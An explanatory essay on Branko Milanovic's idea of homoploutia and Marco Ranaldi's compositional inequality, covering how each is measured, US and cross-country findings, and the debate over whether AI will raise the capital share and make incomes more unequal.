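# Homoploutia, Compositional Inequality and the Gains from AI: Branko Milanovic's Analysis

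## What homoploutia is and how it is measured

Homoploutia is the situation in which the same people have both the highest capital incomes and the highest labor incomes in a society. The economist Branko Milanovic coined the word from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". The usual measure is the share of people in the top tenth by capital income who are also in the top tenth by labor income. In the United States, that share rose from about 10 percent in 1950 to about 30 percent in 2018. The idea has a new use in analyzing artificial intelligence (AI), because if AI raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, the effect on inequality depends on who those owners are and what other income they have.

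Milanovic, a research professor at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and a senior scholar at its Stone Center on Socio-Economic Inequality, studies the distribution of income within countries and across the world. The word "homoploutia" comes from his book *Capitalism, Alone* (2019). *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanovic, 2026), an essay he wrote with Nils Gilman, credits it to another of his books, *The Great Global Transformation*, but *Homoploutia*, Berman and Milanovic's main statistical study of the subject, cites the 2019 book.

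### Two kinds of income, and two classes

Labor income is income from work: wages, salaries and, in most datasets, the earnings of the self-employed. Capital income is income from ownership, such as interest, dividends, rent and profits. Researchers define the two differently. In *Capitalization of the World*, Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) count as capital income only cash that clearly comes from property: interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. They exclude self-employment income because it mixes labor and capital income in unknown proportions. They also exclude the rent that homeowners save by living in their own houses.

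The capital share is the part of a country's total income that goes to owners of capital, and the labor share is the rest. *Capitalism(s), Alone*, an excerpt from Milanovic's 2019 book, cites Thomas Piketty's figures showing that Britain's capital share moved between 20 and 40 percent from 1770 to 2010.

Inequality among persons requires a different measure, most commonly the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Milanovic (2025) puts the Gini of labor income in rich countries at about 0.55 to 0.6, counting people who earn no wage, and the Gini of capital income far higher. Most households own very little that produces income. In 2022, 59 percent of US households received less than $100 per person from capital. Milanovic and Ranaldi estimate a global capital-income Gini of 0.94.

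Nineteenth-century economists could treat capital income and labor income as going to different people. Milanovic calls a society in which the rich live only from capital and everyone else only from labor "classical capitalism", and takes Britain before 1914 as the nearest case. Its rich were financiers, rentiers and owners of large industrial holdings, none of whom worked for an employer. Inequality was high because capital was concentrated among a few owners, but they did not also earn the highest salaries.

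In 1941 the American political theorist James Burnham announced the end of this order in *The Managerial Revolution*. He argued that capitalists had led their economies into mass unemployment and left large sums of money idle, that states were stepping in, and that power would pass to the managers who knew how to run factories and government agencies. Any remaining capitalists would live in leisure. He did not expect socialism to follow, because it required abundance, which unlimited human wants made impossible. Burnham regarded the Soviet Union as the first managerial society and thought Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and New Deal America were moving in the same direction.

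Milanovic (2024), in *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later*, accepts that Burnham's theory fitted the facts of 1940 well but says it was wrong within five years. Burnham's managers could rule only where the state owned most of the means of production. The United States returned enthusiastically to private property, and even in China private firms now account for most output and employment. Milanovic also rejects the milder version, popular in the 1960s, in which managers form a third class between owners and workers. In a September blog post, Milanovic (2025) called the managerial revolution "overblown". He argues that highly paid people instead became capitalists themselves, through savings or inheritance. In the 2026 essay, Milanovic and Gilman write that managers rose "into" capital.

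That last claim is partly about power, but income data can support only the part about income. Burnham asked who controls production, and counting people with high salaries and high dividends does not show who does. A surgeon with a large share portfolio, for example, can have both without controlling any company.

### H10,10

Berman and Milanovic measure homoploutia with an index that they write as H10,10. Mark the tenth of the population with the highest capital income, then separately the tenth with the highest labor income, and count the people who have both marks:

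H10,10 = 10 × (people in both top tenths) ÷ (total population)

In a country of 100 people, the top tenth by capital income and the top tenth by labor income each have 10 members. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, on average 1 person would be in both groups. H10,10, the share of top capital earners who are also top labor earners, would then be 1 in 10, or 10 percent. In the United States about 3 people in 100 are in both groups, which gives 30 percent. Under strict classical capitalism nobody would be in both, and the index would be 0. Because the two groups are the same size, the index also equals the share of top labor earners who are top capital earners.

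Milanovic often gives the figure in another form, as the share of the top tenth by *total* income that is also in the top tenth by both capital and labor income. The two figures need not agree. Someone who ranks tenth out of 100 people by both capital and labor income could rank only nineteenth by total income, behind nine people with much larger capital incomes and nine others with much larger salaries. But Berman and Milanovic found that in every year of the US data, everyone in the overlap was also in the top tenth by total income. So the 3 people in the overlap are among the 10 with the highest total incomes, which again gives 30 percent.

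These people are the homoploutic class, which Milanovic, in *New Capitalism II*, puts at about 3 percent of Americans. Their two incomes need not be equal, since someone who draws two-thirds of a large income from property can still be in the top tenth by salary. They also don't need a fortune. Milanovic and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of their essay, put the average capital income of the class at about $20,500 a person, or more than $80,000 a household. Households receive this on top of a very good salary, and having both incomes protects them if either one fails.

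### The United States since 1950

No single source covers the whole period, so Berman and Milanovic used three.

| Dataset | Years | Unit | Capital income includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg Income Study (LIS), based for the US on the Current Population Survey | 1974, 1979, 1986, 1991–2019 | Household | Interest, dividends, rents, royalties |
| Distributional National Accounts (DINA), which combine tax, survey and national accounts data | 1962, 1964, 1966–2020 | Adult, with income split equally within a tax unit | Income from housing, shares, interest, business assets, pensions and insurance |
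| SCF+, an extended version of the Survey of Consumer Finances | 1950–2016, mostly every three years | Household | Rent, interest, dividends |

H10,10 was about 10 percent after the Second World War. It rose to about 25 percent by the early 1960s, fell to about 17 percent by 1985, and then rose to about 30 percent in 2018. Estimates from the three sources differ by at most five percentage points, except in 1971, when the SCF+ sample was unusually small, and they move together from the mid-1980s.

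Three sources therefore show the rise since 1985, but only one covers the starting point of 10 percent, because neither LIS nor DINA reaches back to the 1950s. Chance alone would produce 10 percent, so the America of 1950 was already some way from the classical model, in which the figure is close to zero. The reported tripling of homoploutia was also not steady, since the level in the early 1960s was closer to today's than to that of 1985.

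In LIS data, the top tenth by capital income stood, on average, between the 45th and 48th percentile of the labor-income ranking until the early 1990s. By 2019 their average position was the 64th percentile. Over roughly the same years, the share of top capital earners who were in the bottom tenth by labor income fell from 19 percent to under 10 percent. People in both groups are the closest match in the data to the old rentiers, though they would also include retired people living on their savings. Elsewhere in the distribution, the link between the two rankings changed much less.

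To look for causes, Berman and Milanovic compared H10,10 from 1986 to 2020 with the capital share, the top tenth's share of all capital income and the top tenth's share of all labor income. The top tenth's share of labor income fits best by a wide margin. On its own, it statistically accounts for 96 percent of the variation in H10,10, against 29 percent for the capital share. This only suggests a cause, because any two series that rise for 35 years will look closely related.

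They offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that as top salaries rose faster than others, the people who earned them could save and invest much of their pay and eventually receive large capital incomes. The other is that higher pay drew people who already had capital into demanding jobs that their parents might not have bothered with. In ProMarket, an online economics magazine, they add that lower tax rates on high earnings may have helped, and that rich families may have stopped treating a university education as a luxury and begun using it to secure good jobs.

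### Two points out of ten

Between 1986 and 2020, the top tenth's share of total US income rose from 37 to 47 percent. Berman and Milanovic attribute 2 of those 10 percentage points to homoploutia.

Suppose two people earn salaries of 100 and 20, and one of them also receives 50 in capital income. If the lower earner owns the capital, their total incomes are 100 and 70, and the richer person has 59 percent of their combined income. If the higher earner owns it, the totals are 150 and 20, and the richer person has 88 percent. The salaries, capital income and capital share are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from who owns the capital.

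Berman and Milanovic carried out the same exercise for the whole country. For each year they took the actual distributions of labor income and capital income and joined them with a Gumbel copula, a formula in which one parameter sets how strongly a high rank in one distribution goes with a high rank in the other. They then kept the matching as it was in 1986 while salaries, capital incomes and the capital share changed as they did in history, which is what "other things equal" means here. By the late 2010s the top tenth's share in this hypothetical America was about 2 points lower than in the real one.

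In a second run, they fixed the capital share at its 1986 level and let homoploutia rise, which made a difference of less than half a point. About three-quarters of the total increase came from labor income and capital income each becoming more unequal. Homoploutia can also raise the top tenth's share only so far. With 2018 incomes, even if the top tenth by labor income and the top tenth by capital income had been exactly the same people, they would have received about 54 percent of all income.

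The 2 points are an accounting result, not necessarily a causal effect. If wider pay gaps allowed high earners to buy capital, then part of homoploutia's contribution is an indirect effect of pay. The wording of the journal version, *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic, 2023), is slightly more cautious about this than that of the working paper. Its abstract uses "accounts for" to link the increase in homoploutia to 20 percent of the rise in inequality, where the working paper used "explains". The copula is also an approximation. It leaves out many of the capital-rich people with little labor income and slightly understates the overlap.

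Economists also disagree about the size of the 10-point increase. The figure comes from DINA, which Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman built. Zucman has described a series of studies that find a smaller increase in US inequality, mainly because they find less growth in wealth and capital income at the top. A different total would change the share of the increase attributed to homoploutia.

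### Other countries

For other countries there are only LIS surveys, mostly from 2015 to 2018. In figures Milanovic published in 2025, homoploutia is almost 30 percent in the United States and Italy, 16 percent in Japan and South Korea, 9 percent in Hungary and 8 percent in Brazil and Mexico. In China it was 32 percent in 2013, higher than in any other country.

The order at the top of this list is less certain than it appears. Milanovic and Gilman call the United States the most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese figure. They also group Italy with Spain, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, where the homoploutic class is 2 to 2.5 percent of the population. That corresponds to an H10,10 of 20 to 25 percent, noticeably below the 2025 Italian figure.

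The low figures for Brazil and Mexico raise a different problem. Milanovic interprets them as a sign that classical capitalism persists there. The rich do not live from salaries, and successful doctors and lawyers do not own enough to count among the top capitalists. But 8 percent is close to the 10 percent that chance would give, and well above the zero that a complete separation of the two groups would give. Milanovic also finds that more than 95 percent of people in both countries have no capital income or only a trivial amount, so the top tenth by capital income must include many people who get almost nothing from capital. The 8 percent is therefore good evidence that few Brazilians and Mexicans are rich in both capital and labor income, but weaker evidence about how the real owners of capital in those countries earn their living.

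### Disguised pay, missing gains and the origin of the wealth

Measuring homoploutia depends on telling capital income from labor income, and in the United States the tax system gives people a reason to blur the two. Many private firms there are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no profit tax themselves, and their owners report the profit on their personal tax returns. A doctor who owns a practice can therefore take some earnings from work as salary and some as profit. If statisticians count the profit as capital income, the doctor may appear in the top tenth of both capital and labor income, even though all of the money is pay for work.

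Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, tried to find out how common this is. They linked 11 million firms to their owners through tax records and looked at what happened to profits after an owner died or retired. When an owner who earned over $1 million a year died before old age, profits fell by 82 percent compared with similar firms. After a retirement, they fell by 83 percent. If the profit had been a return on buildings, machines or money, most of it should have survived. Averaging over several groups of top earners, Smith and colleagues concluded that about three-quarters of top pass-through profit is a return to the owners' own work, contacts and reputation. With that correction, 67 percent of people earning over a million dollars get most of their income from labor, compared with 35 percent when only wages are counted.

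This mistake can raise or lower measured homoploutia. It wrongly includes some people, like the doctor above, and leaves out others who belong, since an owner who takes all pay as profit may look like someone who does not work. The greater worry is that it may distort the trend, because firms have been switching to the pass-through form since the mid-1980s, just when H10,10 began to rise.

Berman and Milanovic ran two checks in their appendix. First, they removed the richest 1 percent from the DINA data, assuming that disguised pay is mostly found there, and recalculated the index. It was slightly lower, but its correlation with the original series was above 0.99 from 1962 to 2020. Second, they used income as reported on tax returns and tested two extreme assumptions, treating all business income first as labor income and then as capital income. Under both assumptions, the trend from 1970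 to 2000 was almost the same as in the main series.

The second check is better because it does not depend on where in the distribution the disguised pay is. However, both tax-return series diverge from the main series after 2000, which Berman and Milanovic attribute to other differences in definition. The size of the most recent increase is therefore less certain than that of the increase between 1985 and 2000. Still, LIS and the SCF+ count self-employment earnings as labor income, and both show an increase over the same years as DINA.

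Capital gains, the profit from a rise in an asset's price, raise the opposite problem because LIS leaves them out. A founder whose shares double in value but pay no dividend has no capital income from them in these surveys. Berman and Milanovic exclude gains from their main figures in all three datasets, but adding them to DINA hardly changed the result. One reason is probably that H10,10 counts people, not dollars. Someone whose dividends already put them in the top tenth stays there however large their gains. Capital income that goes unreported in surveys probably matters little for the same reason, since about two-thirds of it belongs to the top 1 percent. The DINA check does not cover the comparison between countries, which uses only LIS.

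None of these datasets can show where the capital came from. Milanovic wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet used data that follow the same people over time to find out whether the homoploutic class saved its wealth from salaries or inherited it. There is some indirect evidence for saving. Kaymak, Leung and Poschke (2022), in *Accounting for Wealth Concentration in the United States*, fitted a life-cycle model of households to US data and found that large differences in earnings are the main source of concentrated wealth, although bequests and unequal rates of return together explain about half of the wealth of the very richest. Smith and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the top earners they could link to their parents were "self-made", meaning only that the parents were not in the top 1 percent. A child of parents at the 97th percentile would therefore count as self-made.

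The answer may also change from one generation to the next. Berman and Milanovic expect homoploutia to grow whatever started it, because parents with capital can pay for the education that leads to the best-paid jobs. A first generation that entered the class by saving would then have children who both inherit capital and earn high salaries.

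## When a larger capital share makes incomes more unequal

Suppose two people have a combined income of 100, with 60 going to the richer one and 40 to the poorer one. In society X, each gets 20 percent of their income from capital and the rest from work. If the capital share doubles to 40 percent because each person's capital income doubles and their wages fall by a quarter, the split stays at 60 and 40. In society Y, both people earn 40 from work, and the richer one also gets 20 from owning all the capital. The same change cuts each wage to 30 and raises the capital income to 40, so the split becomes 70 and 30.

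X and Y began with the same capital share and inequality. They differed only in compositional inequality, which is how much the mix of capital and labor income varies between poorer and richer people. Ranaldi and Milanović (2021) argue in *Capitalist systems and income inequality* that automation can raise the capital share without changing inequality if everyone gets about the same percentage of their income from capital. Milanovic (2025) makes the same argument about AI, using an example of three people with incomes of 150, 60 and 3, who each get a third of their income from capital. If everyone's capital income doubles, their total incomes rise to 200, 80 and 4, and the richest person still has 50 times the income of the poorest.

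Marco Ranaldi, an economist at University College London, developed the concept of compositional inequality in his doctoral thesis. Earlier studies of the link between the capital share and inequality had reached conflicting results. *Income Composition Inequality* (Ranaldi 2020) cites two of them. Bengtsson and Waldenström found a strong link that had grown stronger over a century, while Francese and Mulas-Granados, who studied up to 93 countries, found that the split between capital and labor was not a major factor in inequality. Both findings could be correct if the link depends on who owns capital and if ownership differs between places and periods.

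### The IFC index

Ranaldi measures compositional inequality with the income-factor concentration (IFC) index. It starts from the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of all income the poorest 10 percent, 20 percent and so on receive. Three more curves also rank people by total income but track capital income, and all three end at the capital share.

- The zero-concentration curve is the Lorenz curve multiplied by the capital share. It shows how capital income would add up if everyone had the same mix.
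- The actual-concentration curve shows how capital income does add up.
- The maximum-concentration curve gives all capital income to the richest people and assumes that they have no other income. It stays at zero for everyone below them, then runs parallel to the Lorenz curve.

Call the area between the zero and actual curves A, and the area between the zero and maximum curves B. The index is then

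I = A ÷ B

The income-factor concentration index is 0 when everyone has the same mix of capital and labor income, and 1 under classical capitalism. It would be negative if capital income went mainly to the poor, which Ranaldi and Milanović consider unlikely in any real country.

With only two people or groups, Ranaldi's formula usually reduces to 1 minus the ratio of the poorer group's share of capital income to its share of total income. Society X scores 1 − 40/40 = 0, and society Y scores 1 − 0/40 = 1. He suggests this version for periods with little data, but it is rough. In 2016 the poorer half of Dutch households had 22 percent of total income and 6 percent of capital income, so this version gives 0.73, while the full index was 0.63.

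People can receive equal amounts of capital income and still have different mixes of capital and labor income. In one of Ranaldi's examples, three people have 10, 30 and 60 percent of total income, and each receives a third of the capital income. Capital makes up a larger part of the poorest person's income than of the richest person's. A larger capital share would therefore help the poorest person most, and inequality would fall.

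### How much the Gini coefficient changes

The effect on overall inequality follows from a standard way of splitting the Gini coefficient:

G = πC_K + (1 − π)C_L

Here π is the capital share, and C_K and C_L are the concentration coefficients of capital and labor income. A concentration coefficient resembles a Gini coefficient for one kind of income, except that it ranks people by their total income. C_K is therefore high only if a few people receive most of the capital income and those people are near the top of the distribution of total income. If many capital owners were retired people with modest incomes, C_K would be well below the Gini of capital income.

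If C_K and C_L stay fixed, the Gini, G, changes by C_K − C_L for each unit increase in the capital share, π. If C_K is 0.8 and C_L is 0.4, the Gini is 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44 at a capital share of 0.1 and 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 at a capital share of 0.2. A rise of ten percentage points in the capital share therefore adds 0.04 to the Gini.

Keeping the coefficients fixed means assuming that everyone's capital income grows by the same percentage, that everyone's labor income shrinks by the same percentage, and that people stay ranked by their old incomes. In practice some owners of capital would overtake some high earners. This would put the Gini above 0.48, because ranking people by anything other than their current income gives a lower figure. It would be a more serious problem if the new profits went to a few companies or the wage losses fell on a few occupations, because C_K and C_L would then change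 too.

The IFC index has the same sign as C_K − C_L, so it shows whether a larger capital share raises or lowers inequality. Calculating the size of the effect requires the difference itself.

### Does a larger capital share also raise the IFC index?

Ranaldi and Milanović argue that it very likely does. In terms of the concentration coefficients, the index is

I = π(1 − π)(C_K − C_L) ÷ 2B

The product π(1 − π) grows with π until π reaches one half, so the index rises if B hardly changes. They expect B to change little because it is the difference between the areas under the zero and maximum curves, and both areas grow.

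That assumption does not hold well at low capital shares. In the example above, A rises from 0.018 to 0.032 when the capital share goes from 0.1 to 0.2. At the lower share, B is at most 0.028, the whole area under the zero curve. If B stayed there, the index would rise from 0.64 to 1.14, above its maximum of 1, so B must also grow. When the capital share is small, the area under the maximum curve is tiny, so B is close to π(1 − G)/2 and grows almost in proportion to π. The index is then roughly (C_K − G) ÷ (1 − G), which barely changes, from 0.64 to 0.62.

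At the other extreme, the argument fails for an imagined economy in which AI does most of the work and capital takes most of the income. Once capital takes more than half of all income, π(1 − π) starts to fall. As π approaches 1, nearly everyone's income comes almost entirely from capital, the zero and maximum curves converge, and both A and B shrink to zero. The formula for the Gini still works there, and income inequality approaches inequality of capital income.

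Greater concentration of capital income is a clearer case. It raises both the Gini and the IFC index.

### Forty-seven countries

Ranaldi and Milanović calculated both measures from 302 household surveys in the Luxembourg Income Study, covering the years 1995 to 2018 and 47 countries with almost 4.4 billion people. They counted interest, dividends and rent as capital income, and wages, self-employment income and pensions as labor income. They split each household's income equally among its members.

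Countries with higher compositional inequality tend to have higher income inequality. Most Latin American countries are high on both, with an average IFC index of 0.51 and an average Gini of 0.54, and India is close to them. This is consistent with the low homoploutia in Brazil and Mexico. Fifteen countries, most of them rich, cluster at an IFC index between 0.25 and 0.4 and a Gini between 0.3 and 0.45. Taiwan and Slovakia are low on both measures.

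Across all countries, the correlation between compositional inequality and the Gini is only 0.25, so differences in composition account for about 6 percent of the variation in the Gini. Ranaldi and Milanović nevertheless describe the relationship as rather strong. A country whose IFC index is one point higher has, on average, a Gini 0.13 points higher. Leaving out the Nordic and Central European countries raises the correlation only to 0.28 and the Gini difference only to 0.15 points. At that rate, the difference in compositional inequality between Latin America and the rich countries outside the Nordic group would explain two or three of the 13 Gini points that separate them. Much of the rest must come from unequal pay, since most income in these surveys comes from labor.

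The argument about a rising capital share concerns what happens within one country when that share changes. It follows from the arithmetic of the Gini, so the weak correlation across countries does not undermine it. The correlation does show that how capital and labor income are mixed is a poor guide to how unequal a country is today.

### The Nordic exception

The Nordic countries have the same average IFC index as Latin America, 0.51, but an average Gini of only 0.36. Finland's index of 0.57 is higher than Mexico's. The averages below come from Ranaldi and Milanović, and the last row applies the Gini formula to them.

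| | Nordic countries | Other advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| IFC index | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Capital share in surveys | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| C_K (capital income) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| C_L (labor income) | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Rise in Gini if the capital share rose by 10 percentage points | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |

In the Nordic countries, capital income is more concentrated and labor income more equal than in other rich countries. Overall income inequality is low because labor income is by far the larger part of the total. Ranaldi and Milanović trace this pattern to a compromise of the 1930s, in which owners kept their right to accumulate capital and central bargaining kept wages close together. More recent policy has favored owners further. In the early 1990s, Nordic governments began to tax capital income at a flat rate well below the rates on labor income, and Sweden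 and Norway later abolished their inheritance taxes.

The same features make inequality in these countries rise more when the capital share rises, as the last row shows. Equal wages lower inequality today but widen the difference between C_K and C_L. Ranaldi similarly argues that taxes and transfers that mainly even out labor income reduce inequality now but raise compositional inequality, so a later increase in the capital share raises inequality more. The last row is only a rough guide, because the capital shares in the table are far below those in national accounts, and Milanovic and Ranaldi stress that surveys miss much capital income. If most of the missing income belongs to the rich, the true C_K is higher in both groups.

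Pensions explain part of the Nordic exception. In a second calculation, Ranaldi and Milanović counted private and occupational pensions as capital income instead of labor income, reasoning that they are returns on past savings. Denmark, Norway and Sweden then joined the main cluster of rich countries. Finland's IFC index fell from 0.57 to about 0.05, and Britain's from 0.27 to 0.05. Many people who are not rich receive such pensions, which spreads capital income across the income distribution. Ranaldi and Milanović call this "pensioner capitalism".

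The joint study's high Nordic figures come from the calculation that treats all pensions as labor income, and they fall when private pensions count as capital income. This does not support Milanovic's claim in his 2025 post that the figures are high because private pensions count as capital income, so that retired people live from capital while younger people live from wages.

A drop from 0.57 to 0.05 also shows how much the index depends on definitions. Ranaldi's study of six European countries, which used a different survey, put Finland at 0.45 in 2016. It counted only interest, dividends, rent, individual private pension plans and part of self-employment income as capital. The treatment of housing can matter as much as the treatment of pensions. *The Evolution of Income Composition Inequality in Italy, 1989–2016*, by Roberto Iacono and Ranaldi, found that compositional inequality fell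 over the period, but the result depended on counting the rent that homeowners save by living in their own houses. Rent that tenants paid became more concentrated.

This matters for AI because the index treats all capital income alike. A pension fixed in advance does not rise when company profits do, and generally neither does the rent a homeowner saves. A country can therefore have a low IFC index and still be poorly protected against a rise in the kind of capital income that AI would increase. On the other hand, surveys record nothing for workers who are still paying into a pension fund, although higher share prices would make them richer too.

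### Equal composition and rich people with both incomes

No country in the study combines very low compositional inequality with high income inequality. The combination is mathematically possible, since Milanovic's three people have the same mix of capital and labor income and a Gini of 0.46. Ranaldi and Milanović name China and the United States as the closest cases. The evidence for China is fairly good, since its IFC index is similar to those of Taiwan and Slovakia and its Gini is higher than Russia's. The evidence for the United States is weaker, because its IFC index is higher than that of the main group of rich countries and their classification puts it in the middle on both measures. They include it because rising homoploutia at the top might move it toward this combination.

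Ranaldi's *Compositional Inequality* (2024, revised February 2025) concludes that most countries are now far from classical capitalism, with Latin America a notable exception. Ranaldi considers equal composition desirable because it is fair and because it supports growth in which everyone shares in profits. The 2024 abstract gives AI-driven accumulation of capital as a reason to study the subject, while the revised abstract refers more generally to a rising capital share. Equal composition would stop a larger capital share from widening existing income gaps, even one of 50 to 1, but it would not by itself make incomes more equal.

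Homoploutia offers no such protection, though it is easy to confuse with equal composition. Even the 2021 study uses "homoploutic" for societies in which the capital share is about the same at every level of income. Milanovic usually uses the word to describe only the people at the top, not the whole population as equal composition does.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, total income is 10,000 and the capital share is 20 percent. The ten richest people each earn 260 from work and 200 from capital. The other 90 each earn 60 from work and own no capital. Homoploutia is at its maximum, with an H10,10 of 100 percent, but the IFC index is about 0.91, close to that of classical capitalism.

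If the capital share doubles to 40 percent, each of the ten has 195 from work and 400 from capital, and each of the others has 45. The top tenth's share of all income rises from 46 to 59.5 percent. If each of the 100 people had instead received 20 percent of their original income from capital, the top tenth's share would have stayed at 46 percent.

Homoploutia reduces the effect of a larger capital share on inequality, because the ten people at the top lose some of their salaries when the labor share falls. If they had owned the same capital but had no salaries, and the other 90 had shared all the labor income, the top tenth's share would have gone from 20 to 40 percent, a rise of 20 points instead of 13.5. High salaries at the top raise C_L and bring it closer to C_K, which is why, as Milanovic notes, a homoploutic elite tends to lower the IFC index. Inequality in the country with high salaries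 at the top is less sensitive to a change in the capital share, but it is higher both before and after the change.

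## Whether AI raises the capital share, and who receives it

The calculations so far have taken a rising capital share as given. Milanovic argues that AI will raise the capital share and that, because capital income goes mainly to people who are already rich, incomes will become more unequal. In *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies*, he wrote that this follows "almost necessarily". In a later essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, he calls it likely but not certain.

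### Profits, capital and income

The capital share equals the profit rate (annual profit divided by the value of the capital that earns it) multiplied by the ratio of capital to national income:

capital share = (profit ÷ capital) × (capital ÷ income)

If a country's capital is worth four years of its income and earns 5 percent a year, its owners receive 20 percent of all income. If capital grows to six years of income and still earns 5 percent, they receive 30 percent. The return would have to fall to about 3.3 percent to keep their share at 20 percent.

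In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) expects AI to raise the amount of capital per worker and is confident that the profit rate will not fall far enough to offset this. But the formula for the capital share uses the ratio of capital to income, which can stay constant while capital per worker rises. Suppose capital grows from 400 to 600. If income stays at 100, the ratio rises from 4 to 6. If AI also makes the economy more productive and income grows to 150, the ratio stays at 4 and the capital share at 20 percent. Milanovic leaves open whether AI will add much to total output or mainly replace people in producing the same things, though his premise that the capital share will rise is safer in the second case.

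Milanovic sees reasons why the profit rate could rise or fall. It could fall because companies may invest so much in AI that their capital grows faster than their profit. A lower profit rate would not by itself reduce capital's share of income. If profit rises from 20 to 27 while capital rises from 400 to 600 and income from 100 to 110, the profit rate falls from 5 to 4.5 percent, but capital's share of income rises from 20 to 24.5 percent.

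On the other hand, AI may make older capital worthless, as it does some skills. The average profit rate would then recover because the same profit would be earned on less capital, but the capital share would not change. Suppose income is 100 and capital of 600 earns 30. If a third of the capital becomes worthless without any loss of profit, the profit rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, the ratio of capital to income falls from 6 to 4, and the capital share stays at 30 percent. The owners of the obsolete capital lose, and Milanovic expects some of them to be ruined.

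How quickly the profit rate falls as capital accumulates depends on how easily firms can replace labor with capital, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The table applies the standard constant-elasticity formula to the case above, in which capital grows from four to six years of income and the profit rate starts at 5 percent.

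| Elasticity of substitution | New profit rate | New capital share (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 30% |

More capital therefore raises the capital share only if the elasticity is above 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not replace labor easily in the United States. For example, a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. On those estimates, adding more machines of the existing kind would lower the capital share. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to change this because the new machines would not need workers to use them.

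Milanovic treats AI as less of a break with the past than Trammell and Patel do. He compares it to the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that replaced cotton workers in the 1820s. A machine that takes over tasks from workers can raise the capital share even when the elasticity is below 1, because it changes how firms produce rather than just adding equipment. But Piketty's figures show that two centuries of such machines did not permanently raise Britain's capital share. So the mule comparison gives less support to a lasting rise than Trammell and Patel's claim that AI is different.

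### Could a fully automated economy make a profit?

In another essay, *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, Milanovic argues that AI could eliminate profits if it took over the whole economy. He reaches this conclusion from both Marxist and neoclassical economics.

In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their own wages, and machines produce none. Suppose an automated sector has 100 invested in machines and employs nobody, while a labor-intensive sector has 20 in machines and 80 in wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 80. Competition equalizes profit rates, so the total surplus of 80 on a total capital of 200 gives both sectors 40 percent. The automated sector earns 40 without any workers, through the prices at which the two sectors trade. Without the labor-intensive sector, there would be no surplus and therefore no profit.

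The neoclassical version is about demand, since a fully automated economy pays no wages and Milanovic asks who would then buy its output. He concludes that profits would fall to zero unless the state redistributed a great deal of income or labor-intensive work expanded. He expects such work to expand, in areas such as nursing, sports, fine cooking and really good teaching. He writes that an AI-generated skater might be just as beautiful to watch as a human one, but people would value the human more.

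A reader who commented on Milanovic's essay answered the point about demand with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In an economy without a government or foreign trade, all income is wages or profits, and all spending is consumption or investment:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel, which leaves

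profits = owners' consumption + investment

Wages can be zero while profits are large. If an automated economy produces 100, and its owners consume 30 and spend 70 on new robots and power plants, they buy everything it produces and their profits are 100. If they want to consume only 30 and invest 40, firms cannot sell all they could make, and the shortage of buyers that Milanovic describes appears. His conclusion that profits would disappear along with wages is too strong, because owners would also have to stop consuming and investing.

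Rich owners tend to save much of their income, so the risk is real. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, models an economy in which AI capital shifts income toward owners who save a lot, and their savings gradually push down the interest rate. This can sustain an economy with a lot of capital, although such an economy need not come about by itself. Returns fall in this model, as Milanovic thinks they might, and the capital stock stays high.

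Trammell and Patel's forecast is almost the opposite of Milanovic's. They think that interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 percent, and that the capital share would approach 100 percent. They assume that owners' savings become new capital, so there is never a lack of buyers. This leaves out slumps that could occur during the transition, but it is enough to show that full automation and high profits are compatible.

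Milanovic's labor-intensive sector also creates a difficulty for his own first premise. If profits required human work to expand as much as AI does, wages would hold up and the capital share might rise little. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, includes a formula for how this could happen. People's satisfaction is

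10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work they buy. Each further machine-made good adds less satisfaction, so its price falls. If L stays at 1 and K grows from 1 to 10, labor's share of spending rises from 9 to 99 percent. Machines produce ten times as much, but nobody will pay much for it.

The essay nevertheless concludes that the labor share will probably approach zero, or survive only because of a few people such as top entertainers. Milanovic's skater would be one of those people. A few stars could keep the labor share up while most people's wages shrank relative to the economy, and labor income would then become much more concentrated too.

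### Obsolescence

The economist Albrecht accepts that easier substitution of capital for labor could raise the capital share from 30 percent to 40 or even 70, but he disputes that it must go on to 100. He argues that this would happen only if human labor became worthless in every task or capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine earns enough to keep people investing, no matter how many machines there already are.

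Fast progress in AI makes it harder for the capital share to keep rising, because it makes existing AI equipment obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers want another 3 percent for waiting to consume, a machine has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. Once returns on additional machines fall below that, investment only replaces old machines and the capital share levels off.

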